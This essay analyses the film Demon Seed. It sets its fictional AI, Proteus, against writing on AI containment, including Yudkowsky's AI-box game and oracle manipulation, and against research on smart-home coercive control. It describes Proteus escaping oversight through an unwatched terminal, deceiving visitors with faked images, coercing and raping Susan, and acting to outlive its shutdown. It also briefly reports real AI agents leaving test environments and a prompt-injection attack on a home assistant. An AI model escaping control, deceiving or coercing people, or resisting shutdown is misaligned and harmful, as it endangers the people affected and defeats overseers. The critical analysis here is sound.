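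Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, tried to show this with a game in 2002. He played the machine and a volunteer played the keeper. They typed messages to each other for at least two hours, and the keeper could refuse release for any reason or none. The first two keepers had been sure that nothing could persuade them, but both let him out. He won one of three later games, which were played for higher stakes. These results count against the common reply that a sensible keeper would just say no, but five games between people prove little about machines. The players also kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge what worked.

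In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom discussed oracles, machines that only answer questions. Alex tells Proteus that it is this kind of machine. One danger they considered was that an oracle might manipulate the people questioning it.

Alex, however, is a keeper who refuses easily, and Proteus hardly tries to persuade him. It states what it wants, insults the species it wants to study and asks when it can leave. Yet it is well placed to bargain. It has just found a treatment for the disease that killed Alex's daughter, and it could offer him more treatments or point out how many children will die while it works on manganese. A player in Yudkowsky's game would probably start that way. Proteus saves that sort of persuasion for Susan, after it has got out and trapped her.

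### What the film gets right and what it assumes

The film's answer to the confinement argument is that a machine may never need to persuade its keeper. Alex firmly refuses Proteus, but his refusal covers only the terminals he is thinking about. To contain Proteus, the staff would have to know about and close every connection it has, because it needs only one to escape. Serious safety writers discuss faulty hardware and forgotten links alongside persuasion, but persuasion makes a better story and has had most of the attention. The film is a useful corrective because it made a carelessly managed terminal frightening 25 years before Yudkowsky's first game.

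The film also makes the people's behaviour convincing. ICON's staff see several warnings, but each has an ordinary explanation or reaches someone who is preoccupied. Alex's marriage is ending, and Walter thinks he is dealing with a faulty gadget. The sponsors have a leukaemia treatment to patent and hope to get large amounts of metal from the ocean, so they have good reason to leave the machine running a little longer.

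In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that real AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had left test environments and broken into other systems.

Proteus, voiced by Robert Vaughn, wants to be free from the moment it can speak, and nobody asks where the wish came from. Alex gave it problems to solve and a store of human knowledge, and the film also takes for granted that a mind built from these will resent its work and long to feel the sun. That may be true, but the film gives no argument for it. Safety writers generally argue that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid confinement, even without such a longing, because it can achieve more outside.

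The terminal also does more than an ordinary one could. In time-sharing, the user normally placed the call and typed the commands, and the computer sent back results. For Proteus to switch on a terminal miles away and control the house through it, Alex must have left the line open and wired the terminal to Alfred. He might well have done both, given how he lives, but the film doesn't say so.

Proteus never really leaves the laboratory. Its brain is a mass of RNA in steel globes, which cannot go down a telephone line. Only its voice and its control of the machinery reach the house. The Scalar essay from the University of Southern California instead describes its consciousness as travelling through the network, and many viewers probably picture it that way. Safety writers usually worry about software that could copy itself onto other computers, because switching off the original would then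 achieve little. Proteus has no copy, so ICON can still kill it by shutting down the machine at the institute. Proteus knows this and has to finish what it wants from Susan before they do.

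## How does Proteus turn the house into a prison?

Proteus turns the house into a prison mostly by using equipment that Alex Harris has already installed. The house has voice-controlled locks, steel shutters, cameras in the rooms and a robot arm, and Proteus takes over the computer that runs them. The only large machine it has to build is the polyhedron, which is made of folding metal triangles and can go where the robot arm can't.

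### The parts of the house

The characters call the home system the Enviromod, and its voice is called Alfred. According to Triskaidekafiles' *Demon Seed (1977)*, a jokey but careful scene-by-scene review, Alex loads three months of instructions from a large floppy disk before he moves out, because his housekeeper wants to know who will run the house without him. The review adds that Susan may stay only until she finds somewhere else to live. Alex therefore still controls the house after he leaves. Isaacson, in *The tradwife-ghost in the machine*, points out that Alex never explained to Susan how his security devices work.

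| Part | Its ordinary job | What Proteus does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Alfred | Obeys spoken orders and runs the other systems | Ignores Susan's orders |
| Doors and locks | Open and lock on command | Keeps them locked, even when Susan tries them by hand |
| Steel shutters | Keep intruders out | Closes them over the windows |
| Telephone | Connects the house to other people | Blocks Susan's calls and makes its own |
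| Cameras and screens | Watch the rooms and show who is at the door | Watches Susan and shows false pictures |
| Kitchen | Serves drinks and whole meals from a panel in the wall | Serves what Proteus has chosen, and later becomes unbearably hot |
| Underfloor heating | Warms the rooms | Triples the output |
| Joshua | Does simple household jobs | Carries Susan and ties her down, and later fires a laser |
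| Basement workshop | Gives Alex somewhere to tinker | Examines Susan there and builds the polyhedron |

Susan distrusts the house from the start, and Isaacson thinks she associates it with her cold, absent husband. Little White Lies' *Why Demon Seed is the perfect companion piece to…* describes the house as a refuge that turns into a trap, which is how such stories usually work but doesn't quite fit Susan.

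Frame Rated compares the locked-down house to a panic room, a fortified room where people hide from intruders. A panic room is safe only while the person inside controls the lock, and in this house the computer controls it. Alex thought about burglars when he designed the system but seems never to have considered that the computer might give the wrong orders.

DVD Talk notes that the shutters never appear in outside shots of the house, and asks how anybody would get out if the power failed during a fire or an earthquake. The risk of being trapped is the worst fault in the house's design. Electric locks in real buildings generally have a handle or bar that opens the door from the inside without power. The Harris house apparently has none, and a single mechanical handle would have let Susan leave on the first morning.

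### From the wrong coffee to the lockdown

Proteus starts with small things. Most accounts begin with the alarm in the night and the cream in Susan's coffee, but Isaacson mentions an earlier incident, when the house serves Susan a glass of milk before bed. Isaacson thinks Proteus is treating Susan like a child, which seems right and suggests that the cream was deliberate too. Proteus may already be deciding what she should eat and drink, as it clearly does the next day when it calculates her breakfast.

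During the first night, while Susan sleeps, Proteus begins work in the basement. In the morning it watches her in the shower through the house cameras. The scene shows that Proteus is already spying on Susan while she still thinks she just has a faulty coffee machine. The Scalar essay overlooks this use in the plot when it calls the scene "narratively inconsequential", but it fairly observes that the scene invites the audience to share the computer's voyeurism.

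The cameras are bulky, with two lenses side by side. McKenzie notes in *Enter the Blue Void* that a blue glint appears in both lenses when Proteus takes over the cameras, which makes the lenses look like eyes. When the film shows what Proteus sees, it stretches the picture sideways.

Proteus reveals itself only when Susan tries to go out. She tells the door to open, and when it doesn't, she tries to open it by hand and fails. When she turns to the windows, shutters close over them. She picks up the telephone, and a voice says it will not put the call through. According to the 2008 plot summary, the same voice then speaks from the house system, introduces itself as Proteus and says she may not leave.

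Waiting this long helps Proteus because at first Susan can report only a fault such as the wrong coffee, which gets her an appointment with Walter Gabler rather than the police. By the time she knows that she has an intruder, she can't telephone anyone.

She then throws the circuit breakers. Triskaidekafiles praises this obvious move because so few people in films about evil computers think of it. The house goes dark, but when she fetches a key and tries one of the doors, an electric shock knocks her unconscious.

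DVD Talk's review questions how Proteus could electrocute anyone after the power had gone off. The film doesn't explain this, but alarm systems normally have batteries in case burglars cut the power, and a house this well defended would presumably have a large backup supply. Triskaidekafiles describes the house as only "seemingly" blacked out. If so, Proteus may have switched off the lights to let Susan believe she had won.

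Joshua, which TCM calls a headless household robot, then lifts her into its wheelchair and takes her to the basement. When she wakes, it has tied her to a bed. Proteus cuts off her clothes and gives her a long medical examination with needles and tubes, recording everything from her temperature to her blood type. It does not ask for her consent or stop when she objects. This is an assault, whatever Proteus intends to learn, and it happens before Proteus has told her what it wants. In the evening Joshua drops her back on her own bed.

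DVD Talk's reviewer is puzzled by the hospital equipment, which is hardest to explain at this point because Proteus has had the workshop for only one night. But the lasers belong to Alex, who uses them early in the film to shape lenses for his glasses. McKenzie notes that Proteus uses them to build, attack and look at things.

### The kitchen

The next morning begins with classical music and sunshine. Proteus announces a perfectly balanced breakfast "for your morning fuel ingestion", and Susan replies, "I am not a motorcycle." When it says it has more tests to run, she throws scrambled eggs over the nearest camera's lenses, shuts Joshua out and says that nothing will make her leave the room.

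This works briefly. The egg has blinded the camera and Joshua is shut out, but Proteus still controls the kitchen. It locks the doors, cuts off whatever Susan might need and triples the output of the underfloor heating, until she can't touch the floor without burning herself. Isaacson describes flames and streaming grease in the oven and burning fragments of dishes across the counters. Susan holds out for hours. Critics who write about housework have found much to interpret in this scene.

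The heat is cruel in a way that the electric shock, which simply knocked Susan out, was not. She stays awake and can stop it at any moment by giving in, so Proteus can treat her surrender as a decision. Heat can also reach her behind a barricade, and it need not damage the body that Proteus wants to use. The eggs are slightly comic, and Triskaidekafiles makes fun of the "impromptu sauna".

The two closest accounts of the scene differ on how it ends. In Frame Rated's version, Susan passes out from heat exhaustion, and the polyhedron bursts up through the floor to get her. In Triskaidekafiles's version, Proteus gets through a door when she is too weak to resist, though she still argues that mind and body are the same thing. Triskaidekafiles places the burst through the floor in a later fight in the same kitchen. It follows the film scene by scene and is probably right about the order. Frame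 Rated seems to have combined two kitchen scenes.

### Susan's double and Walter's death

Walter first visits during the examination, while Susan lies tied up in the basement. He has come about the Enviromod, as she asked, and rings the bell. Proteus shows an image of her on the screen by the front door and tells him in her voice that everything is all right.

Both Frame Rated and Sci-Fi Film Fiesta compare the double to a deepfake, which is a picture, video or voice that software has made to imitate a real person. In 1977 no computer could draw a convincing human face that moved and spoke, let alone one that answered a visitor. In the film, Proteus can work from recordings of Susan made by cameras and microphones all over the house.

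The trick depends on the screen Alex installed at the front door as much as on the picture of Susan. Walter expects to talk to a picture, so he sees nothing odd in it. If Susan had to open the door to speak to him, Proteus would need a body that looked like hers. Her flat, mechanical manner bothers Walter, but he can hardly break into a colleague's house because the colleague's wife was short with him, so he leaves uneasy.

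When Walter comes back, Proteus lets him in and orders the real Susan to get rid of him. It regrets that it has not yet had time to condition her mind, so she will have to act. She is unconvincing, and Walter sees that something is wrong and says he is going to fetch Alex. Proteus could tolerate Walter's suspicion, but it kills him because Alex could have it switched off.

Proteus speaks to Walter openly and sends in Joshua, now armed with a laser. Walter uses a mirror to reflect the beam at a camera, breaking one of its lenses. McKenzie, who is interested in how often men's eyesight fails in the film, points out that Walter breaks his own glasses soon afterwards. Walter gets down to the basement and tries to burn the equipment there. The polyhedron spins towards him, opens, folds around him and crushes him, cutting off his head.

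He is the only person Proteus kills. His death removes the last outsider who was suspicious of the house, so Proteus can now use the front-door screen and the telephone for other purposes. It later telephones Amy, Susan's young patient, to bring her to the door. Proteus had already deceived a visitor with a fake of Susan, and it now shows Susan a false picture of the girl being hurt.

### What the polyhedron can do that Joshua can't

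The robot Joshua is more capable than it looks. It can carry an unconscious woman and tie good knots, and Triskaidekafiles praises its dexterity. But it needs a level floor and an open door, and Susan defeats it by shutting a door. Walter holds it off with a mirror.

The polyhedron is a solid block of metal triangles, joined so that it can open, twist and close into another shape. Frame Rated traces the design to the Platonic solids, the five regular shapes, such as the cube, whose faces are all identical. DVD Talk describes it as the size of a rhinoceros. It moves by rearranging itself and has no wheels, front or obvious weak point.

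The polyhedron mainly gives Proteus strength. After Walter's death, Susan notices the torch he used in the basement, drops her shawl over it and picks it up without the cameras seeing. She then burns out a set of cameras in the kitchen. Joshua can't stop her while she has the torch, so Proteus sends up the polyhedron, which breaks through the floor and wrecks the rest of the room. Locked doors can no longer protect Susan, because Proteus can break its way in.

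The polyhedron that Proteus uses as a battering ram can also do fine work. While Proteus explains its plans, the machine moves about the basement laboratory preparing the altered cell with which Proteus will make Susan pregnant, though it is hard to see how such heavy plates could handle a single cell. At the end of the film, the polyhedron guards the incubator.

No one explains where the metal for the polyhedron came from, either. DVD Talk asks whether Proteus made it from the small pieces Alex was working on earlier, and Frame Rated admits that it defies gravity. Everything else in the house exaggerates something people could buy, or at least imagine buying, but the polyhedron is magic. The film needs it because the ordinary house has limits, since a determined person can blind cameras and shut out a wheelchair.

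### How much of this is possible now?

Much of the Harris house's technology is now on sale. People buy locks, cameras, thermostats, lights and doorbells that they can control from a phone, and many talk to these devices. Robotics Through Science Fiction mentions cheap security cameras that let an owner shout at people or squirrels outside. Walter would have more reason to worry today, because software can also imitate a face and a voice well enough to fool a colleague on a small screen.

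The physical prison is harder to reproduce. Most electronic home locks have an inside knob that turns by hand, so someone who hacks one can let a stranger in or keep the owner out, but cannot easily keep anyone in. Underfloor heating normally runs far too cool to burn a foot. Few houses have steel shutters, and people do not own household robots that can tie up an adult.

Robotics Through Science Fiction suggests another reason not to worry, joking that a modern house is unlikely to trap us because we are never there. This joke about working life is little comfort to somebody who works at home, as Susan does, or whose partner decides when they may go out. The person misusing the house may also be miles away, because connected devices are usually controlled through an account, and whoever set it up can keep using it after moving out. Alex, with his three months of instructions, would be in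 that position.

Coercive control is researchers' term for one person's domination of another through surveillance, isolation, threats and restriction. Connected devices can be used for all four. Nellie Bowles's 2018 *New York Times* article *Thermostats, Locks and Lights* describes this kind of abuse, drawing on more than 30 interviews with victims, lawyers, shelter workers and emergency responders. One woman's air conditioner switched itself off, another's front-door code changed every day, and a third kept hearing the doorbell when nobody was there. Bowles found that one partner usually installs the equipment, understands it and holds the passwords.

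These incidents closely resemble the first morning in the film. Each looks like a malfunction, and a woman who complains about it risks being told, as Walter tells Susan, that the thing is only a gadget.

The most detailed study is *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail* by Sophie Stephenson and colleagues (2023), whose title could also describe Susan's experience. They interviewed 20 people who had experienced this kind of abuse or knew of it secondhand, and collected 39 instances, ranging from hidden tracking devices to harassment with thermostats and light bulbs. Victims struggled to prove what was happening, and those who still lived with the abuser could do almost nothing to stop it. The study shows how the abuse works, but 20 interviews are too few to estimate how common it is.

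When people use technology to control a partner, surveillance seems to be a larger part of the problem than locks or heating. *Supporting Socially Constrained Private Communications with SecureWhispers* (2025), which considers how people under a partner's surveillance might send messages undetected, sums up several earlier studies. Tseng and colleagues read internet forums about infidelity and found people monitoring partners through shared accounts, home routers and recording devices. Ceccio and colleagues surveyed online shops and found more than 2,000 devices that could be used to spy on a partner, many of them openly advertised for it. Stephenson's research on connected devices found mostly audio and video surveillance. The film roughly matches this pattern, since Proteus watches Susan for longer than it does anything else to her.

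In a 2019 study cited in *A Systematic Review on Crimes facilitated by Consumer Internet of Things Devices* (2025), Roxanne Leitão worked with survivors of partner abuse to anticipate how smart homes might threaten them. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026) examines the threats that domestic workers in Britain see in AI-driven home devices. Like Susan, these workers spend their days among devices that somebody else chose and controls, though an employer's camera is not equivalent to what happens to her.

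The main difference from *Demon Seed* is that a person is in control in the documented abuse cases. A husband, a former boyfriend or somebody else with the password uses the thermostat to frighten a woman, and he would probably find another way if the thermostat were an ordinary one. The film is a poor guide to who is dangerous because it makes the machine the abuser and treats Alex, who built the system and never taught his wife to use it, as merely careless.

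Susan needs somebody to shut down a computer at the institute. If a woman's former partner controls her heating, though, she needs the account in her own name, evidence that a court will accept and, often, somewhere safe to stay before she changes anything, because an abuser who loses access will know that she has found him out.

AI assistants complicate this a little, because they can operate devices themselves. In 2025, security researchers showed that they could make a commercial AI assistant control equipment in a home, including lights and window shutters, without the owner's request. The assistant followed instructions the researchers had planted because it could not tell them from its owner's, not because it had developed a wish to shut anyone in.

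## How does Proteus try to make Susan agree?

Proteus spends much of the film trying to win Susan over, though it could make her pregnant by force, just as it has already locked her in, strapped her to a bed and examined her. It wants her agreement because it needs her to love the child. Pynadath's practical explanation is that somebody has to raise the child, and a machine in Proteus's position is unlikely to survive long enough to do it.

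Getting Susan to agree is much harder than imprisoning her, because Proteus wants her to look after a child for years after ICON has switched Proteus off. By then it won't be able to lock her in or hurt anyone. A threat can make someone hold still or put down a knife, but only while somebody is there to carry it out. Most of what Proteus tries is therefore badly suited to making her care for the child after the shutdown.

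### Explanation, reward and punishment

Proteus examines Susan before explaining what it wants. In Triskaidekafiles's account, she learns only after the ordeal in the overheated kitchen that it wants a child. It then says it will take one of her cells, alter the genetic code and use the result as sperm. The pregnancy will last 28 days.

Proteus seems to expect that Susan will cooperate once she understands. "Susan, I am reasonable, but you do not respond to reason," it tells her, a line Pynadath picks out as characteristic. It treats her refusal as a failure to follow the argument, though she has understood it and said no. Pynadath also jokes that Proteus mentions its leukaemia treatment the way a suitor works his achievements into the conversation. The treatment matters more to Susan than that comparison suggests, because her daughter died of leukaemia.

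The rewards Proteus offers are meagre. Susan could have arranged the perfectly balanced breakfast and the classical music for herself before it arrived. Its punishments are much more inventive. According to Mawr Gorshin, after Susan throws egg over the camera, Proteus calls her defiance "stupid" and orders her to clean the lenses, and it heats the kitchen only when she refuses. Gorshin compares this with the 1997 rewrite, where Proteus has Susan struck and then says she drove it to violence. The comparison is a good one because in both versions Proteus hurts her and treats the injury as her own fault.

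Susan comes out of the kitchen exhausted but still arguing that mind and body are the same thing. If she is right, Proteus can't use her body as equipment and leave the rest of her unharmed. Proteus wants a child because it finds being a mind without a body intolerable, so it has no good answer to her argument, but it carries on anyway.

### The electrodes

Proteus also tries to bypass argument by using electrodes to reach Susan's amygdala. This small cluster of nerve cells, found deep in each side of the brain, helps people learn what to fear and gives experiences much of their emotional force. Triskaidekafiles mentions hypnosis at about this point, perhaps meaning the same scene, and compares it to a date-rape drug.

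The idea was topical. In *Violence and the Brain* (1970), the neurosurgeon Vernon Mark and the psychiatrist Frank Ervin described using electrodes to stimulate, and then destroy, parts of the amygdala in patients with epilepsy and violent outbursts. Michael Crichton's novel *The Terminal Man* (1972) is about a man with electrodes in his brain. In reality, stimulating the amygdala can cause sudden fear or anger, and occasionally a pleasant feeling, but it can't produce the lasting love for one particular child that Proteus needs.

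Proteus appears to know that the method has limits. After Walter Gabler's death, it tells Susan that it would rather have her cooperation than break her mind. Triskaidekafiles calls this "the world's worst seduction". The statement is a threat, even though it sounds considerate, because it tells Susan what will happen if she keeps refusing. Proteus also has a selfish reason to hold back, since a woman with a broken mind would be no use as a mother.

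### Amy at the door

Amy is a troubled girl whom Susan treats at home. In an early session, quoted by McKenzie, Susan tells her that they are there "to learn not to hide our emotions". Susan also complains that society sees children "as machines to be systemized". The film thus shows early on that she cares about children and hates to see anyone treat them as units. Proteus later exploits her concern for children, but also treats them in the way she hates.

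By Amy's second scene, Susan has burned out a set of kitchen cameras with Walter's torch, and the polyhedron has wrecked the room. Susan picks up a carving knife and threatens to kill herself rather than have the child. Amy, in a blue dress, then appears on three security screens, pushing the doorbell. Proteus says it will kill the girl unless Susan puts down the knife. Susan hesitates, and the screen shows the doorbell electrocuting Amy. Susan drops the knife. Proteus tells her, "Look at the screen!" It now shows Amy unharmed, because Proteus had faked the pictures of her death.

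McKenzie points out that the film shows the fake through Proteus's stretched camera view, so the audience believes it too. Viewers have spent half the film learning that this view shows what Proteus sees, but here it shows something that never happened.

Proteus seems to take Susan's threat to kill herself with the knife seriously. Pynadath, who reads the scene as game theory (the mathematical study of how rivals choose their moves), thinks instead that Proteus sees at once that she is bluffing and ignores her. But according to Triskaidekafiles, Proteus foresaw the threat and had already called Amy to the house, which it would hardly have done if it expected a bluff. The threat is also the best one Susan has, because Proteus is short of time and controls no other house with a woman and a laboratory in it.

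Pynadath is more persuasive about why Proteus fakes Amy's death. If Proteus had killed her, it would have had nothing left to threaten Susan with, and the child's disappearance would have brought her parents and the police to the house. By faking the death, Proteus makes Susan feel the loss but can still threaten to kill Amy. Walter's body makes the threat believable, since Susan knows that Proteus does kill people. The trick should also make her doubt the next picture, but if she dismisses a real one, someone could die.

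This gets Susan to put down a knife at once, but it is about the worst thing Proteus could have done to make her love its child. Proteus needs her to care for children, and it has used that care to hurt her.

### The mathematics of necessity

Directly after the trick, in a speech that McKenzie quotes, Proteus tells Susan that she understands neither it nor "the mathematics of necessity". It would destroy 10,000 children, it goes on, if its own child could not be born otherwise. It states only this conclusion. The reasoning behind it seems to be:

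1. The birth of Proteus's child is worth more than the lives of 10,000 other children.
2. It is right to destroy something of less worth if that is the only way to secure something of greater worth.
3. So if the birth required those 10,000 deaths, Proteus would be right to cause them.

Isaacson adds in a footnote that sacrificing one woman, Susan, looks minor next to 10,000 children. Proteus presumably picks such a large number to make its demand seem modest.

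This argument involves very little mathematics. It depends on its first premise, and Proteus offers almost nothing to support that. Proteus says that it offered man "the triumph of reason" and that men rejected the offer, whereas "My child will not be so easily ignored." On this view the child is valuable because people will listen to it. But people listened eagerly to Proteus when it produced a leukaemia treatment, and stopped only when it refused to help with the mining. Humanity could have the rest of Proteus's knowledge without the child. Proteus is the one that clearly gains from the birth, because it hopes to live on in the child's body.

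Proteus also sets the value of its own child, decides how many other children that child is worth and takes the benefit, while Susan and the 10,000 have no say. This makes the speech less utilitarian than it sounds. Utilitarians judge acts by their effect on everyone's welfare and count each person equally, so they would not let a father give his child the weight of 10,000 others because it is his. Proteus's attitude is closer to ordinary parental favouritism, taken to a monstrous extreme. Most people think a parent may rescue his own child from a fire before a stranger's, but very few think he may harm the stranger's child to benefit his own.

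Proteus's claim of "necessity" is also doubtful, because Proteus created the emergency it cited. Susan might have killed herself and ended the plan if Proteus had not threatened Amy, but she was holding the knife only because Proteus had imprisoned her and meant to rape her.

McKenzie makes the best case for Proteus. Alex experimented on apes to find a treatment for the disease that killed his daughter, and the sponsors would wipe out sea life for metal. People accept such things because they consider the victims less intelligent. McKenzie asks why Proteus may not treat people the same way if it is as far above them as they are above apes. Anyone who believes that intelligence gives a right to use lesser creatures has to answer this. One possible answer is that intelligence gives nobody that right. In that case, Proteus still has no claim on Susan, and Alex may have wronged the apes.

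Proteus seems to hold something like this view when it talks about fish. It refuses to help kill sea creatures for metal, and says it is interested in "the future of your children". Triskaidekafiles calls it a "hypocritical calculator" for this. The two positions are logically compatible, since Proteus could believe that metal is worth very little and its own child a great deal. But in that case it reasons as ICON does, weighing other creatures' lives against something it wants, and differs only in what it wants.

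TruStory FM's *The AI Experience*, a podcast episode on machines in horror films, compares Proteus to the paperclip maximizer, a later idea about an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which would destroy people if they got in the way. The comparison suits the speech about the 10,000 children, because nothing in it suggests that Proteus would stop at 20,000. But it doesn't suit the rest of the film, where Proteus endangers its own plan by refusing to help with the mining.

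Isaacson thinks the film half admires Proteus's logic and compares that logic with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Isaacson's extreme example is the Zizians, a small offshoot of the rationalist movement whom American authorities have linked to several killings. It is fair to worry about people who trade present lives for a vague future good. But effective altruists are known for insisting that a stranger's child matters as much as one's own, which Proteus denies.

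### The dead daughter and the visions

Proteus reminds Susan of the daughter she lost. According to Frame Rated, she finally agrees when Proteus explains that it will design the child to look like the dead girl. Other summaries describe the resemblance as a surprise in the last scene, and they are more likely to be right, because Susan tries to kill the child when she first looks into the incubator. She probably would not have done so if she had expected to see her daughter's face, though the child's metal shell might have made her forget the promise.

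If Proteus did make the promise, it was the cleverest of its methods and in some ways the cruellest. Unlike a threat, the promise could still influence Susan after ICON had shut Proteus down, because she might love a child with that face whatever she felt about its father. Proteus would also be using her grief to get her to accept a rape. And she could not check the promise. Proteus had just shown her a death that never happened, so it could as easily promise a likeness it did not intend to produce.

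Proteus's last offer to Susan is a set of visions. It says it can't touch her as a man could but can show her "things that I alone have seen", meaning its telescope pictures of distant galaxies. In a passage from *Science Fiction Cinema* (2007) that Collecting Koontz reproduces, Christine Cornea says that Proteus intends the images to "seduce, pacify and placate the unwilling human victim". "Pacify" seems the best of the three verbs, because the visions arrive with the impregnation, when Susan has nothing left to decide, and so do more to calm her than to persuade her.

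Proteus keeps trying to persuade Susan during the pregnancy. When she doesn't want to eat, it insists that she eat for her own health and the child's, and shows her a scan of the child in her womb. Triskaidekafiles doubts that the sight would improve anyone's appetite, but expectant parents often feel closer to a baby once they have seen a scan, and Proteus may be counting on this.

### How Susan fights back

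Susan refuses, argues and attacks, and when those fail she turns to deception. After Walter's death she buys time by letting Proteus explain its plan at length, and she asks why it needs her if it can build such elaborate machinery. The delay lets her get hold of Walter's torch. She has noticed that Proteus wants to please her, so when it asks whether anything would calm her down, she uses the offer to get back to the kitchen with the torch, apparently by asking for tea.

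*Demon Seed (1977)*, a review on the film blog She Blogged By Night, is unimpressed by these efforts. The reviewer thinks that Julie Christie comes across as too strong for the part, and that the film cuts Susan's escape attempts short, as though nobody could be bothered to make her seem properly trapped. Susan has some good ideas but rarely gets to learn from a failure and try again. This is a reasonable complaint about the staging, but each attempt finds a real weakness. She blinds the cameras, shuts out Joshua and threatens the one thing Proteus can't replace. Proteus responds with something worse each time, and after Amy, Susan has nothing left to try that would put only herself at risk.

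McKenzie's account of the struggle is too even-handed. McKenzie describes a "bitter race to manipulate each other" in which both eventually give way, Susan to insemination and Proteus to being shut down, and says that neither is more rational or more moral in the Amy scene. But Susan deceives her captor to escape and threatens her own life, while Proteus threatens a child's life so that it can commit a rape. Proteus also doesn't give way to Susan, because ICON shuts it down after finding out about the telescopes and she has no part in the decision.

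### Does she consent?

Reviewers describe the outcome differently. Frame Rated says Susan "eventually consents, albeit under prolonged duress". She Blogged By Night says she "finally succumbs to Proteus's threats" and calls what follows rape, as Isaacson does. TCM describes a woman "repeatedly restrained and assaulted against her will". Frame Rated also says Proteus brutally coerces her, so the disagreement is partly about wording. The Frame Rated reviewer probably means only that she says yes in the end, but even that is hard to confirm because none of these critics quotes her agreeing.

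Even if Susan said yes, she would not be consenting, because a person consents only when she agrees and could have refused. England's Sexual Offences Act 2003 similarly requires that a person agree by choice and have the freedom and capacity to make that choice. It also presumes that there was no consent if the accused was holding the person prisoner, unless there is evidence to the contrary. Susan's agreement would fail on every one of these points. Proteus has punished each of her refusals, first with an electric shock, then with heat, and then by making her watch a child die. It has also interfered with her brain. Proteus will make her pregnant whatever she says, so her answer can affect only what else it does, and to whom.

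"Consents under duress" is close to a contradiction. If a man signs away his house at gunpoint, his signature is real, but it shows fear rather than consent.

The case is harder if Frame Rated is right about the daughter, because Susan might then have truly wanted the child, at least for a moment, rather than simply surrendered. But wanting a child who looks like her daughter doesn't mean accepting rape as the way to have one. She would also have formed the wish as a prisoner, on the word of a captor who controls everything she sees and has been manipulating her emotions with electrodes, so neither she nor anyone watching could tell how much of the wish was her own.

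The film makes the coercion clear by showing every threat, and when Proteus talks about cooperation, the audience has already seen what happens to Susan when she doesn't cooperate. It shows much less of what giving in means to her. She goes from dropping the knife to the visions with hardly a scene of her own in between, and She Blogged By Night wishes the film had looked more deeply at her acquiescence. A scene in which she thought it over, or was too tired to go on, would have settled most of the argument among reviewers. Instead the film shows galaxies, and Isaacson thinks this invites the audience to feel awe at what Proteus is doing to her.

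## Why does Proteus want a child, and what does the film's ending mean?

Proteus intends to live on in the child because it expects ICON to switch it off and wants to feel things it can only observe. It also believes that people could dismiss a machine but will have to accept a human being. It seems to succeed in the last scene, when a girl who looks like the Harrises' dead daughter opens her eyes and speaks in Proteus's voice. The film ends before anyone can find out who she is.

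### What Proteus wants a body for

During the impregnation, as its blue lasers scan Susan, Proteus complains that it can see but not touch. It says of its makers, "They've constructed eyes for me so that I can watch the show." McKenzie, who quotes the line, thinks Proteus's whole plan comes from its wish to touch and feel the physical world.

Other critics think Proteus mainly wants to survive. Frame Rated describes the child as a gamble, because ICON can switch off a machine without qualms, but killing a flesh-and-blood child would be murder. Paul Sherman, reviewing the DVD for TCM, thinks Proteus wants its opinions, including its concern for the environment, to outlast the shutdown, in which case it needs an heir more than a new body. The plot summary on the fan site Horror Guys gives Sherman some support, since in it Proteus tells Susan that it wants to fix the world and that its child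 will do so.

If Proteus wants protection or influence, a body is only a tool, and another tool might work as well. But it needs a body if it wants to know what sunlight feels like on skin. The Scalar essay treats the body as a tool, describing a hybrid that "combines human mobility with computer intelligence". Proteus hardly needs a child for mobility, since it already has the polyhedron, which can come up through a kitchen floor, but it does lack a body that people would hesitate to destroy.

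In the most detailed accounts of the film, Proteus takes over the house before anybody plans to shut it down. If they are right, survival can't be its original motive. Proteus most likely wanted a body for its own sake, and the danger from ICON then gave it practical reasons to get one quickly.

Splice Today's *Julie Computer* (2020) considers Proteus's desire for a child a fatal flaw in the film. The review argues that software can copy itself or upload itself to a network, but Proteus acts as if it has to reproduce as humans do. Its organic brain partly explains this. That explanation weakens once Proteus claims it can move its mind into a child, since it could presumably then move it into another machine. But ICON could switch off that machine too, people could go on ignoring it, and it would be no more able to feel the sun.

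### From Susan's cell to the incubator

In most accounts, Proteus makes the sperm from Susan's cells, changing the genetic code to make the result its own. It then rapes her to make her pregnant. Faber says Proteus makes the sperm from its own synthetic organic material, which would make it a father in a more literal sense. This is probably a slip, since Proteus tells Susan it will use her cells.

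According to Horror Guys, a scan during the 28-day pregnancy shows the child growing at nine times the normal rate. That nearly fits the timeline, since nine times 28 is 252 days, two weeks short of the usual time between conception and birth. Growth this fast would be very hard on Susan. To reach an ordinary birth weight in four weeks, the child would have to gain about 120 grams a day, roughly four times what a foetus gains near the end of a normal pregnancy. All of that would come from her body, which makes Proteus's insistence that she eat one of the film's more realistic details.

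Susan gives birth at night, under a tent-like structure, with Proteus's help. Before she can see the baby, Proteus shuts it in an incubator. Proteus intends to keep the child growing there, so that the newborn becomes a girl of about five within days at most. According to Horror Guys, Proteus also intends to transfer its intelligence to the child.

The film doesn't explain how a mind gets from steel globes at the institute into a child's brain. The RNA in Proteus's brain may be a clue. The American psychologist James McConnell, who championed the old idea that RNA stores memories, claimed that flatworms could acquire memories by eating trained flatworms. The screenwriters may have imagined Proteus's knowledge passing into the child as a chemical too.

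### How bad is the biology?

Splice Today calls the film "scientifically illiterate", while Kimberly Lindbergs, writing for TCM, thinks that science has caught up with it. Lindbergs lists cloning and artificial insemination among the things that have since become fact, but doctors and farmers were using artificial insemination long before 1977. In vitro fertilisation would be a better example, since the first baby conceived that way was born in July 1978, fifteen months after the film opened.

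Making sperm from an ordinary body cell, the step that sounds silliest, belongs to a real field called in vitro gametogenesis. In 2016 Japanese researchers turned cells from the tails of adult mice into eggs, a few of which became healthy pups. Human cells are much harder to work with. In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University placed the nuclei of skin cells in donated human eggs, made the eggs discard about half their chromosomes, and fertilised them with sperm. Of 82 such eggs, about 9% developed for six days, and all of those had abnormal chromosomes.

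The Oregon team made eggs, but Proteus has to make sperm from a woman's cells, which is harder still. Her cells have no Y chromosome, which carries genes that sperm need to develop. Sperm and eggs also carry different chemical marks on certain genes, and an embryo normally needs both sets. Researchers in Tokyo got round the second problem in 2004 by altering a gene in mice, and produced a healthy mouse with two mothers. Proteus's claim that it will have to change the genetic code is therefore more sensible than it sounds.

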